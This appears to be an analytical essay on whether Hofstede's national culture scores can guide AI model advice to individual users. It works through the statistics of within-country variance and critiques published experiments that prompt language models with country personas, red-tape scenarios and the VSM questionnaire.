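We can estimate how often a guess from nationality would be wrong, using readiness to contradict a manager as an example. We measure it in units that make the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) 1 across everyone. We assume that answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in every country, and that differences between country averages account for 10% of the variance. The country averages then have a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32.

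A country whose average is 0.32 above the overall mean is quite different from one whose average is 0.32 below it. If the averages also follow a bell curve, only about one country in six has a higher average than the first, and about one in six has a lower average than the second.

If we pick one person at random from each country, the person from the higher-scoring country will score 0.63 higher on average. But individuals vary around their country's average with a variance of 0.9, so the difference between the two people has a variance of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 1.34. The person from the lower-scoring country scores higher when the difference falls more than 0.63 ÷ 1.34 = 0.47 standard deviations below its average, which happens 32% of the time on a bell curve.

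The same calculation with other shares gives:

| Share of variance between countries | Gap between the two averages | How often the person from the lower country scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (Hofstede's IBM figure) | 0.41 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.63 | 32% |
| 20% | 0.89 | 24% |
| 31% (questions on sexuality) | 1.11 | 17% |

Nationality carries some information, since the last column would otherwise be 50%. But when the share is 10%, an assistant that ranked pairs of such users by nationality would still get about one in three wrong. Even for countries two standard deviations either side of the mean, it would get 17% wrong. These figures are rough because real attitudes don't follow neat bell curves and some countries are more divided than others. They also assume that researchers have measured the averages correctly, which is doubtful for several of Hofstede's dimensions.

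### Do occupation, class or age work better?

Taras and colleagues also grouped their samples by factors other than country. Among the personal characteristics, occupation accounted for the most variation. With only seven categories, including manual worker, top manager and student, it accounted for about half of the variation in power distance. It also accounted for more of the variation in individualism than country did.

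Country explained 18.5% of the variation in masculinity, compared with 12.8% for occupation. The researchers still preferred occupation because it separated people more clearly after they adjusted for the number of groups. They had sorted the samples into 32 countries and regions but only seven occupations, and having more groups tends to explain more variation by chance. Socio-economic status gave similar results to occupation, as expected, since they had largely inferred it from occupation. Education and decade of birth did about as well as country for power distance and uncertainty avoidance.

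Age and gender were poor ways to group people. The results don't support the claim in the paper's discussion that both matter more than country. The test for gender was also weak, because the researchers knew only the percentage of men in each sample. They compared mostly male, mixed and mostly female samples, so they couldn't detect differences between men and women within a mixed sample.

Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. This is plausible for power distance, and the finding justifies asking about the user's job. A junior nurse and a senior engineer in Osaka, for example, probably need different advice on contradicting a superior. But the finding doesn't justify replacing the country profile with a lawyer profile. The figure of one half applies to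 averages of samples, so occupation would account for much less of the variation among individual people. A lawyer profile would also be a group average, and it would misdescribe unusual lawyers just as a country profile misdescribes unusual Japanese people.

### The case for starting from the average

The best defence of country averages is that an assistant has to start with some assumptions about a user. If the only information available is that she lives in Japan, an assistant that ignores it will still use the defaults from its training, which may reflect the habits of American offices.

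In the example above, where 10% of the variance is between countries, guessing a person's attitude from her own country's average gives a typical error of 0.95. The error is 1.00 when guessing from the world average and 1.14 when guessing from the average of the country on the other side of the world average. Knowing her country therefore improves the guess only slightly, but assuming the wrong one makes it noticeably worse, which is a reasonable argument for telling a model where its user lives.

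The country average can still serve as a first guess about a user, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, shows how quickly to revise it. The starting estimate is the country average, and its uncertainty is the variance within the country. Each thing the user reveals about herself is a noisy observation, because people express themselves loosely and their moods change. If the observations are independent and their noise has the same variance as the differences within the country, then after n observations the revised estimate gives their average a weight of n/(n + 1) and the country average a weight of 1/(n + 1).

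Say that the average readiness to contradict a manager in some country is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that what the user says about herself points to 80:

| Observations | Weight of the country average | Estimate for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 |
| 2 | 33% | 67 |
| 4 | 20% | 72 |
| 9 | 10% | 76 |

One remark from a user is as informative about that user as the whole national survey, and after four remarks the survey adds little. However many thousands of people the survey covered, it can only estimate the country's average, and the user may be far from that average.

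If the noise variance were four times as large, one remark would carry only 20% of the weight and four would carry half. Four complaints about the same bad meeting are closer to one observation than to four. General opinions may also be poor evidence of what people want for themselves. Hofstede found that in countries where IBM staff preferred a more directive boss, they also agreed more often that employees should have a greater say in management's decisions.

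A user who writes "I have decided to object, help me word it" leaves almost no doubt about what she wants, so her country's average should not change the model's estimate of it. Even a user who only asks whether to contradict her manager gives some evidence, since she is at least considering it.

A national average is also the wrong starting point for people who consult an AI system about office politics. They are not a random sample of their country, and they are probably younger and better educated than most. The error shrinks as the system gets more evidence about each person.

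The influence of a profile in a system prompt does not fade in this way by itself. The text is the same at the twentieth message as at the first, so the developer has to rely on the model to discount it. A fixed formula does not solve the problem either. If a system always gave the country profile and the user's own style equal weight, the balance would be right after one observation of this kind, but after four the country profile would have two and a half times the weight it should have.

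### When an average becomes a stereotype

Stereotyping means treating a person as having the traits attributed to a group, without regard to evidence about that person. By this definition, an assistant prompted with the Japanese average would be stereotyping a user if it kept applying that average after she had described herself, but not if it adjusted to what she said.

McSweeney repeats a business case that easily meets the definition. The chairman of DaimlerChrysler reportedly decided against appointing a Japanese manager to run a plant in India because he believed that "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" do not go together. He could easily have found out that the manager was a Buddhist with an American MBA and that most of the plant's workers were Muslims.

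Telling a newcomer that open disagreement in meetings is unusual in many Japanese firms may be useful and true, so objecting to every use of a group average seems too strict. Some people would object because even an average that the assistant drops at once treats the user as a specimen before she has spoken. An average that is correct for the country can still be a stereotype, because it may be wrong for the user. An assistant can usually find out by asking one question, and a guess is harder to excuse when the evidence is easy to get.

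The model's wording also affects whether it stereotypes the user. "Many people in your position would raise this privately; would your manager mind hearing it in the meeting?" uses the average but lets the user correct it, while "As a Japanese employee, you will value harmony" states it as a fact about her. A developer can test for stereotyping by keeping the country fixed and changing what the user says about herself; if the advice stays the same, the model is relying on the stereotype.

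A national average can be much less accurate for a minority than for the majority. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a country and averages 40 on some attitude, while the majority averages 65. The national average is 62.5, which is 2.5 points from the majority's average and 22.5 points from the minority's. The Culture Factor notes that white Americans still score as more individualistic than Hispanic Americans, yet its table has one number for both. The countries of the Arabic-speaking region also share one set of scores, although Hofstede saw clear differences among the Arab students at Sharjah, with Syrians highest on power distance and Egyptians lowest.

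For migrants, the developer also has to choose which country's scores to use. A Brazilian engineer who moved to Tokyo at 30 would get Japan's profile if the software went by location and Brazil's if it went by nationality, and either could be badly wrong. People with parents from two countries might get a blend. Hofstede's original individualism scores for Japan and the United States, 46 and 91, average 68.5, but someone who is deferential to her grandparents in Kyoto and blunt with colleagues in Boston isn't moderately individualist in both places. In *Dr Kristine Marin Kawamura interviews Geert Hofstede, PhD* (Kawamura, 2013), Hofstede said that everyone carries several layers of culture at once, including those of region, religion, gender, generation and class, and that these layers may conflict. A single set of six scores can't represent those conflicts.

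Dissenters are the hardest group to protect from stereotyping, because their nationality and family history don't distinguish them from their neighbours. *Cultural Normativity Index* (Vader, 2025) measures how closely each person's beliefs, values and personality resemble the average profile of their society, and assumes that members share a culture to different degrees. People far from the average may also be the most likely to want help with disagreeing. If so, a country profile would fail most often on the question the Japanese user asked.

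### Was everyone in a country socialised in its culture?

The Culture Factor accepts that not every individual reflects the national culture, but maintains that a country score is "still meaningful" because everyone in the country has been socialised within that culture, whatever their personality.

There is reason to think that a person's country shapes their values. Hofstede told Kawamura that people acquire most of their values in the first ten years of life, from family, neighbourhood and school. In his essay for BBVA OpenMind, he called gender and nationality the most decisive influences on basic values. Taras and colleagues doubt that national borders separate cultures well, but they accept that schools, media and political institutions tend to be national, which gives people in the same country much common experience.

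Taken literally, though, the claim is false. The Brazilian engineer grew up in Brazil, and if values form before the age of ten, as Hofstede's theory holds, he did not get his from Japan. The theory also gives a reason not to treat a country as one environment, because children learn from a particular family and neighbourhood, and these differ greatly between a rich suburb and a poor village.

Growing up in the same country does not necessarily give people the same values. Most survey respondents presumably answered in the country where they were raised, yet the great majority of the variation was still within countries. For example, Hofstede found that people under the same stress reacted in opposite ways.

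A country's score is more plausible as evidence of what others expect of a person, even if it reveals very little about her own values. Someone who grew up in Japan probably knows how Japanese managers expect their staff to behave, whether or not she approves. But expectations often come from laws and rules, which a prompt can state directly. McSweeney points out that nobody needs a theory of shared values to explain why Germans all drive on the same side of the road. A company's procedure for raising objections would be more useful to the assistant than a power distance score.

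Her manager may also be as far from the Japanese average as she is. The user probably remembers what happened the last time someone in the team disagreed with him, and that is better evidence than Japan's score of 54.

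## Prompt experiments that look at behaviour and advice

The way a developer words a country's Hofstede scores in a prompt affects what the model can do with them. Researchers have tried numbers, phrases and randomly drawn scores for simulated people. Some have then examined the emotions that models report in a given situation, and others the advice that models give. No published experiment seems to have separated the effect of the scores from that of the rest of the prompt.

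### Three ways to write Japan's profile

The table shows Hofstede's original scores for Japan in three forms. Liu and colleagues used these phrases for their Japanese characters. The last column gives the values of an invented person, which were drawn at random around the country scores.

| Dimension | Number | Phrase | One simulated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 54 | moderately hierarchical | 66 |
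| Individualism | 46 | moderately individualistic | 31 |
| Masculinity | 95 | high motivation for achievement and success | 84 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 92 | high uncertainty avoidance | 107, cut to 100 |
| Long-term orientation | 88 | highly pragmatic | 79 |
| Indulgence | 42 | moderately restrained | 55 |

Numerical scores keep the most detail, but the model has to interpret them. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape*, gave simulated people their scores and explained only that a larger score means a stronger tendency. By that rule, a Japanese woman with a masculinity score of 95 is an extremely masculine person, which is not what the dimension describes. A model may also recognise Japan's six scores from its training data, in which case the prompt indirectly names the country.

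Phrases are easier to interpret, but someone has to choose the cutoff between "moderately" and "highly". They can also change the concept, as when long-term orientation becomes pragmatism. The individualism phrase in the table fits The Culture Factor's score of 62, not Hofstede's 46.

In the system by Dai and colleagues, cut-off points determine which instruction the model gets. Scores below 35 count as low, scores from 35 to 65 as medium and scores above 65 as high. At high power distance, the model is instructed to respect hierarchy and phrase any push as a suggestion. At the medium level it is instructed to be polite without sounding stiff, and at the low level to speak as an equal.

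On power distance, the dimension closest to the Japanese user's question, Japan scores 54 and the United States 40. Both scores are medium, so the two profiles produce the same instruction. France scores 68, and its profile produces the deferential instruction. Japan is 14 points from each of these countries, but its instruction differs only from France's. Germany scores 35, one point away from the range that produces "speak as an equal".

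In a third method, Ni and colleagues treated each country score as an average, assumed a standard deviation, and drew separate values for each simulated person. This avoids making everyone identical, but it gives each person a power distance score, which Hofstede said individuals do not have.

The assumed spread is also a problem. *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 countries whose power distance scores have a standard deviation of about 23. If 10% of the variance lies between countries, the standard deviation of individual scores within one country should be three times as large, or about 70. A spread that wide cannot fit on a scale from 0 to 100, which suits only national averages.

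A developer who chooses a standard deviation of 15 keeps most of the numbers on the scale but flattens differences within a country, making its people much too alike. Even then, about 37% of the values drawn around Japan's masculinity score of 95 would exceed 100. Replacing those values with 100 would lower the simulated average to about 91.

Before language models could turn Hofstede's scores into behaviour, researchers did it with explicit rules. Gert Jan Hofstede, Catholijn Jonker and Tim Verwaart wrote such rules for simulated traders in *Cultural differentiation of negotiating agents*. The traders bargain over goods whose quality is hidden. Each trader weighs market value, quality and risk, and five Hofstede dimensions adjust those weights. Traders also take account of each other's group and status.

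Test runs confirmed that the program worked as designed, but the researchers still had to validate it against experiments and published cases. A critic could find and dispute the rule that linked a score to an action, but a language model has no such rule to inspect, so researchers have to infer the link from its output.

### Simulated reactions to red tape

Ni and colleagues tested whether models could predict how people in different places react to red tape, meaning procedures that burden people without serving a purpose. They had human data for comparison, which is rare in this field. Fabian Hattke and colleagues had run the original experiment in Germany, and a team including one of Ni's co-authors had repeated it in Hong Kong and Beijing, with 120 to 150 participants in each place.

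Participants learned that they would receive double the promised payment. The control group would get the extra money straight away. The red-tape group would have to wait at least 30 days for a bank transfer and fill in their demographic details again. Software inferred participants' emotions from their facial expressions, which a webcam recorded.

The researchers created 200 agents (simulated people played by a language model) for each place. Each agent had demographic details, a family background, a profession, personality traits, political attitudes and sampled Hofstede scores. The agents received the scenario in German for Germany, Chinese for mainland China and English for Hong Kong. Default agents had no persona and received it in English. The researchers asked the models for a probability for each emotion and repeated every simulation five to ten times.

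The main measure compares the three strongest emotions in the human data with the three strongest in the simulation. It divides the number of emotions that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. Identical lists score 1, two shared emotions score 2/4 = 0.5, and one shared emotion scores 1/5 = 0.2. Averaging several runs can produce other values.

| Model | Germany, default | Germany, conditioned | Mainland China, default | Mainland China, conditioned |
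|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Conditioning barely affected three of the four models but had a large effect on Gemini 3 Pro. It raised that model's overlap with the German participants from 0.25 to 0.50 but cut its overlap with the mainland Chinese participants from 0.42 to 0.10.

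GPT-4o and GPT-5 matched the Germans almost perfectly without any cultural information. The Germans' strongest emotions were anger, frustration and confusion, which most people would guess are reactions to bureaucracy anywhere, so matching them requires no knowledge of Germany. In mainland China, the strongest emotions were fear, surprise and anger, but no model had fear in its top three.

Some of the mismatch may come from the measurements. Ni and colleagues treat the facial data as ground truth because it does not rely on self-reports. But people's faces can show something other than what they would report, and a language model can only produce reports. The researchers also accept that the software's accuracy might vary between cultures.

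The Hong Kong participants showed no clear emotional pattern, so for them the researchers instead measured the share of emotions that red tape reliably changed, which would ideally be zero to match the human result. Conditioning reduced this share from 50% to 12% for GPT-5 and from 11% to zero for Gemini 3 Pro, but increased it from 12% to 25% for GPT-4o and from 13% to 25% for Qwen3-Max.

The second measure is seriously flawed for mainland China. The researchers expected a moderate share and set the target halfway between the models' own average default results for Hong Kong and Germany. A model that hits this target has matched a midpoint between other simulations, which is not evidence about Chinese participants.

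Ni and colleagues conclude that cultural prompting was largely ineffective. This is a fair summary of the combined changes they tested, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Hofstede's scores, because the conditioned agents also differed from the default ones in demographics, personality, political attitudes and, outside Hong Kong, language. The scores might have helped while another difference did harm, or the reverse.

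Language alone can greatly change a model's behaviour. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash bargain over the same 12 second-hand listings in English and in Korean. They kept the American locations and dollar prices, so only the language changed. The two sides reached agreement in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones.

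Buyers opened with almost the same offers in both languages, but sellers conceded more in Korean. The difference was largest for buyers with no assigned personality, whose agreement rate rose from 25.0% to 73.6%. A second model, Qwen3.7 Flash, also agreed more often in Korean, though the gap was smaller and less certain. Translation may have made some instructions stronger or weaker, so the cause may not be cultural. Still, given an effect this large, the switch to Chinese could account for much of Gemini 3 Pro's decline in the red-tape study.

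In the red-tape paper's example prompts, the agents for Hong Kong and mainland China have identical scores on all six dimensions, to two decimal places. Both are 34-year-old software engineers with opinions about the Beijing Winter Olympics, and the Hong Kong agent is applying for a Beijing passport. This may only be a mistake in the appendix, but if the simulation used the same profiles, its Hong Kong agents were mainland agents who spoke English.

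The example prompts also tell agents to follow their cultural factors and react according to their cultural background. These instructions could encourage caricature, because a real person at a passport office isn't trying to act out their nationality.

### Advice from 36 national personas

Kharchenko and colleagues studied advice, which is closer to what the Japanese user wants. They used 50 dilemmas for each of five Hofstede dimensions, leaving out indulgence. In each dilemma, the model must choose between two options, one for each end of the dimension. For example, should two quarrelling children compete or negotiate for their toys? The researchers wrote all the individualism dilemmas themselves. For each of the other dimensions, they wrote ten and used GPT-3.5 to help write the rest.

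They put these questions to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ and Gemma in two ways. In one, they told the model to imagine being "proudly and thoroughly" from one of 36 countries. In the other, they named no country but translated the question into a language closely tied to one. Neither version included Hofstede scores, which they used only to check the answers.

If models followed national values, the share of individualist answers should have risen with a country's individualism score. When prompts named countries, the share rose weakly to moderately with the score. The table gives the range across the five models, along with their accuracy at sorting countries into the two ends of each dimension. The last column gives a baseline, calculated from the paper's country scores, which is the accuracy of putting every country at the same end, assuming the dividing line is 50.

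| Dimension | Correlation with country score | Accuracy | Same answer for every country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.18 to 0.46 | 61–78% | 56% |
| Power distance | −0.49 to 0.14 | 72–86% | 69% |
| Masculinity | 0.02 to 0.26 | 72–75% | 64% |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.03 to 0.39 | 67–72% | 69% |
| Long-term orientation | −0.11 to 0.08 | 58–67% | 58% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive when compared with this baseline. For uncertainty avoidance, the models did about as well as they would have by calling every country uncertainty-avoiding. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored 58% on long-term orientation, the same as they would have scored by calling every country long-term oriented. The models came close to doing that, as more than 80% of their answers across all languages and methods favoured the long-term option. The paper also reports the highest accuracy for each model, which is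 a generous way to present the results.

The results for individualism and power distance are more encouraging, since the best models clearly beat the baseline on both. The negative correlations for power distance are hard to interpret because the table does not show whether the percentages refer to the high or low end of the dimension.

Translating the question often gave a different result from naming the country. For Command R+, the correlation for individualism was 0.46 with named countries and −0.13 with translated questions. For GPT-4, the correlation for uncertainty avoidance fell from 0.39 to −0.35. A language is therefore a poor substitute for a country's name, even when most of its speakers live in one country.

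Some replies were crude stereotypes. Most of Llama 3's answers as a Russian contained the word "comrade". When asked whether to download social media, Command R+ in its Russian persona recommended giving up "weak American" platforms and drinking vodka with friends. It also imitated a French accent. Llama 3 supported its advice as an Armenian with an invented proverb. The instruction to be "proudly and thoroughly" from a country probably made the stereotyping worse. Gemma never mentioned the country and answered as it would have without a persona.

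### An answer key made of national averages

The scoring depends only on which option the model chose, so a reply full of clichés, such as vodka or accents, counts as a success if the model chose the expected one.

The larger problem is that the scoring treats advice as good when it matches the country's score. In one dilemma, a user's relatives have weak immune systems. A medicine would help protect them from infection, but it gives the user nausea and migraines and makes every day painful. Taking it counts as the collectivist choice and refusing it as the individualist one. Indonesia has an individualism score of 5, so the matching advice for a user there is to take the medicine. A sensible adviser would ask how great the danger is and whether a doctor can offer something else, and the answers don't depend much on the user's country.

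Kharchenko and colleagues want advice to fit the country because, they argue, people who act against their society's values may face lasting consequences, including disapproval from their community. An assistant that ignored this risk would serve the Japanese user badly, but it can warn her about likely disapproval without choosing for her.

Under this scoring, a model that always took the national side would get the best possible result, while one that changed its advice after learning about the user's own situation would do worse whenever she differed from the average. The prompts also tell the model to pick a side, which discourages it from asking her a question first.

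The choice of dividing line also affects the advice. Japan's power distance score of 54 is just above the midpoint, so splitting countries at the midpoint classes Japan as hierarchical, which favours advising her to defer. But 24 of the other 35 countries in the study score higher.

Whether a model seems to stereotype Japan also depends on which set of Hofstede scores is used. Command R+ gave individualist answers 72.4% of the time when answering as an American and 19.6% of the time as a Japanese person. The researchers took this gap as a sign of stereotyping because Hofstede Insights gives the two countries similar individualism scores, 60 for the United States and 62 for Japan. Hofstede's original scores were 91 and 46, and against those the same answers would count as good cultural alignment. No people from either country answered the dilemmas, so there is no human advice to show which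 interpretation is right.

The researchers acknowledge that describing a country with a single number can stereotype its people and hide differences among them. They suggest that models should explain the cultural reasoning behind their advice so that users can reject it. They also recommend that models consult verified Hofstede scores, but their experiment does not test this, and it might reinforce the models' tendency to tailor advice to the country instead of the person.

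In *Cultural Adaptability of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Gao, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) gave five models one Japanese office scenario for each of the six dimensions and collected 50 responses per scenario from each model. The prompts were in Japanese and contained no scores. In one scenario, an employee called Sato has to balance his own career goals against those of his team.

The researchers measured whether the wording of each reply was positive or negative and treated this as a sign of cultural values. A positive reply about seniority, for example, counted as support for hierarchy. But a reply can praise a senior colleague and still recommend contradicting him.

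The paper also reverses its scoring for two dimensions between its table and its discussion. In the table, positive replies on masculinity indicate a rejection of gender roles, but in the discussion, GPT-4o's positive replies count as capturing Japan's competitiveness. On long-term orientation, positive replies indicate planning for the future in the table, but negative replies do in the discussion. The paper's rankings of the models on these two dimensions are therefore unreliable.

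### What would isolate the effect of the scores

No published experiment appears to have compared prompting with Hofstede scores to prompting with the country's name alone while keeping everything else the same. None appears to have tested a false profile either, such as Denmark's scores for a user in Japan.

Dai and colleagues come closest. They tested models on a benchmark called CEDAR, in which the correct emotion for a story depends on the culture associated with its language. They compared ordinary role-play with two versions of their system, one using only the best-fitting country profile and the other using a mixture of profiles. These are the scores on the text-only questions:

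| Method | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|
| No cultural method | 31.4 | 37.1 |
| First-person role-play | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| Third-person role-play | 34.8 | 39.5 |
| One Hofstede profile | 41.2 | 40.8 |
| Mixture of profiles | 41.9 | 41.8 |

A single profile beat the better form of role-play by 6.4 points on one model and 1.3 on the other. This is the best evidence that score prompting might add something to a cultural role. But the profile was part of a larger system that also extracts cues from the text, tracks the other person's beliefs and plans a reply, and these steps could have produced the gain even if the scores were useless.

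The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time, using simulated social conversations. The full system scored 3.80 overall, and the unaided model scored 3.56. Without the cultural profiles the score fell to 3.61, but it fell almost as far without the cue extraction (3.64) or the memory (3.65). The profiles helped in this test, but the test doesn't show that they needed to contain accurate information about countries. Instructions to be polite or to offer a clear next step could be useful whatever country scores they were based on.

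In about 70% of those conversations, the leading country profile changed more than twice. A person's culture does not change that quickly, so the system seems to be using country names as labels for passing styles of speech. This may be useful for dialogue, but it provides little evidence on whether Japan's scores describe Japanese people.

A comparison with a prompt that gives only the country's name is essential because the name alone may lead the model to use the textbook profile. If a model already associates "Japan" with group harmony, adding an individualism score of 46 may change nothing. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) asked models to attribute emotions to people of different nationalities and explain their choices. Many explanations repeated the contrast between individualism and collectivism, and some relied on stereotypes, such as the claim that heated discussions are common among Indians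 because of family expectations.

Naming a country sometimes has little effect. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) gave models personas from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark and Japan, partly because these countries differ on Hofstede's dimensions. It compared how the models appraised emotional situations with and without a persona and found no statistically significant difference.

Experiments also need to test irrelevant information, because any addition to a prompt can change the output. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) compared demographic details with placebo details that had no bearing on a rating task. The demographic details changed the ratings more systematically, but some of the placebo details caused larger changes. Researchers who compare a Hofstede prompt only with an empty one could therefore mistake the effect of adding any text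 for cultural knowledge.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) provides a good template for a cleaner test, although it does not use Hofstede's scores. It compares generic, country, demographic and value-based instructions within the same prompt structure, so that only the guidance differs. A similar experiment for the Japanese user could use six versions of the system prompt:

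| Cultural information in the prompt | What it would test |
|---|---|
| None | The model's default advice |
| "The user lives in Japan" | The effect of the name alone |
| The name and Japan's scores | Whether the scores add anything to the name |
| Japan's scores without the name | Whether the model can use the scores by themselves |
| The name and Denmark's scores | Whether the model follows the scores when they are wrong |
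| The name and six figures on Japanese rainfall | Whether any extra numbers would change the advice |

The researchers would have to keep the language, the question and the user's description of herself the same throughout. They would also need to ask a sample of people who work in Japan the same question, so that they could judge the advice against something other than the scores. If Denmark's power distance score of 18 brought the model as close to those people's answers as Japan's 54 did, the improvement would not be due to the content of the profile.

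## Experiments that give models Hofstede's questionnaire

Researchers often test a model against Hofstede's scores by giving it his questionnaire, the VSM 2013. In these tests, naming a country changes a model's answers a great deal but on average brings them only slightly closer to that country's scores. Real people's answers to the same questions hardly match the published scores either, so a close match is weak evidence that a model answers as people do.

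### From one sentence to six scores

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown used what has become the standard design. For Japan, it works like this:

1. The researchers put one sentence in the system prompt: "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question."
2. They ask the 24 questions one at a time and tell the model to reply only with a number from 1 to 5.
3. They repeat the whole questionnaire 50 times. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to its maximum, so that the answers might vary as they would in a human sample.
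4. They average the 50 answers to each question and put the averages into Hofstede's formulas, which gives six scores.
5. They take the distance between each score and Japan's published score, ignoring whether it is too high or too low, and add up the six distances.

A total of up to 90 points, or 15 per dimension, counts as strong alignment, and up to 120 as soft alignment.

Luther and Brown also reworded some of the questions to stop models from refusing to answer. Hofstede's questionnaire asks people how often they feel nervous or tense, but Luther and Brown asked the models how often "the average person" does. The answer is then a guess about other people instead of a self-report, and a model could base that guess on a country's reputation. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tests whether such wordings are interchangeable, using World Values Survey questions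 and newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The wording strongly affected alignment. Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but did not always bring them closer to those of its people.

GPT-5's answers for Japan show what the total distance can hide:

| Dimension | GPT-5, no country named | GPT-5 as a Japanese person | Japan's published score |
|---|---|---|---|
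| Power distance | 14 | 84 | 54 |
| Individualism | 78 | −4 | 46 |
| Masculinity | 68 | 22 | 95 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 30 | 81 | 92 |
| Long-term orientation | 37 | 52 | 88 |
| Indulgence | 84 | −11 | 42 |

The total distance from Japan's scores was 255 points when the prompt left out the country and 253 when it named it, even though all six scores changed. Five moved in the right direction, but three of those went far past Japan's score, and masculinity moved the wrong way. The total alone can't show whether a model ignored the country or caricatured it. *Prompt and Prejudice* (Rajesh, 2026), which uses a different map of values, treats whether a prompt moves the model and whether it moves it in the right direction as separate questions.

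Yong Cao and colleagues gave the questionnaire to ChatGPT in 2023, and Masoud, Liu and colleagues extended the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They didn't know the constants used to calculate the published scores, so they checked whether each model ranked the United States, China and the Arab countries in the right order on each dimension. They scored the rankings from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the correct one. When the models answered as people from these places, GPT-4 averaged 0.11, GPT-3.5 −0.39 and Llama 2 −0.73.

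Comparing rankings avoids the problem of the constant, but three places are too few. They can be ranked in only six ways, so a random guess would be right a sixth of the time, and swapping two neighbours lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.33. Masoud and colleagues also ran the questionnaire only five times. Their printed formula for masculinity gives one pair of questions a weight of 25, whereas Luther and Brown, citing Hofstede's manual, give it 35. If Masoud and colleagues also used 25 in their calculations, their masculinity results are wrong.

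### Eight models and six countries

Across Luther and Brown's eight models, naming the country reduced the total distance by 22.3% for India, 19.1% for Japan, 17.2% for China and 13.2% for the United States. It increased the distance by 3.5% for Iran and 13.6% for France.

Seven of the eight models improved over the six countries together, but the paper exaggerates most of these gains. Its country figures divide the change by the distance before prompting, which is the usual calculation, while its model figures divide by the distance afterwards. The last column below uses the starting distance:

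| Model | Distance, no country | Distance, country named | Improvement in the paper | Improvement from the starting distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1,234 | 931 | 32.5% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1,037 | 792 | 30.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1,174 | 1,006 | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1,215 | 1,050 | 15.7% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,011 | 896 | 12.8% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 | 710 | 668 | 6.3% | 5.9% |
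| GPT-4.1 | 1,015 | 978 | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 699 | 962 | −27.3% | −37.6% |

The correction makes Llama 3.1's result look worse because its starting distance was the lowest. Across all models and countries, the distance fell by 10%, from about 28 points per dimension to 25.

An average error of 25 points is poor, because giving every country 50 on every dimension would produce an average error of only 18. That flat profile differs from the six countries' published scores by about 657 points in total, and none of the eight models did better, with or without being given a country. By Luther and Brown's standard, the flat profile would count as strongly aligned with India and Iran and softly aligned with France and the United States. Many published scores lie near the middle of the scale, so a model that exaggerates a country's differences has a larger error than one that answers near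 50 for every country. Some individual results were much better than the flat profile. GPT-4's answers for Japan, for example, were off by a total of 74 points, compared with 141 for the flat profile.

Every model that played a French person scored closer to the published American scores than to the French ones. On power distance, the eight French personas averaged 27 and the eight American ones 34, but the published scores are 68 for France and 40 for the United States. The models seem to have relied on a general impression of France as a typical Western democracy with little respect for rank, the opposite of what Hofstede found.

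Differences between two countries are better evidence than distances, because the constant cancels out. The next table subtracts each model's scores as an American from its scores as a Japanese person:

| Dimension | Published difference | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +14 | +22 | −3 | +74 |
| Individualism | −45 | −55 | −15 | −92 |
| Masculinity | +33 | +43 | +36 | −46 |
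| Uncertainty avoidance | +46 | +57 | +21 | +48 |
| Long-term orientation | +62 | +37 | −6 | +19 |
| Indulgence | −26 | −62 | −31 | −102 |

DeepSeek V3.1 gets the direction of all six differences between the two countries right, and the size of most of them roughly right. GPT-4 understates several of the differences. GPT-5 overstates the difference in power distance by a factor of five and the difference in individualism by a factor of two.

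This ranking of the models depends on using the old table. The newer scores from The Culture Factor show a near-tie on individualism, and GPT-4's small difference matches that best of the three models.

The variation between models is a more immediate problem for a developer who wants to help the Japanese user. Mistral Large scored 17 on power distance and Llama 3.1 scored 102 when given the same sentence about Japan. A prompt that works well with one model could make another far too deferential.

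### Naming the country or switching the language

The advice experiments suggested that the language a user writes in, such as Japanese, does not by itself give a model the cultural information it needs. The results of the questionnaire studies are mostly consistent with this.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, tested two DeepSeek models and four from OpenAI in English and Simplified Chinese. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They collected 20 completed questionnaires for each combination of model, language and prompt. The totals below add up the distances for all six models:

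| Prompt | Distance from China | Distance from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 1,350 | 655 |
| Chinese, no country | 1,145 | 868 |
| English, country named | 948 | 682 |
| Chinese, country named | 1,059 | 855 |

Switching the prompt from English to Chinese brought the models' answers 15.2% closer to China's scores, but naming China in an English prompt brought them 29.8% closer. Naming China in a Chinese prompt worked less well than naming it in an English one. Naming the United States in an English prompt moved the answers slightly further from the American scores, probably because most of the models were already close to them.

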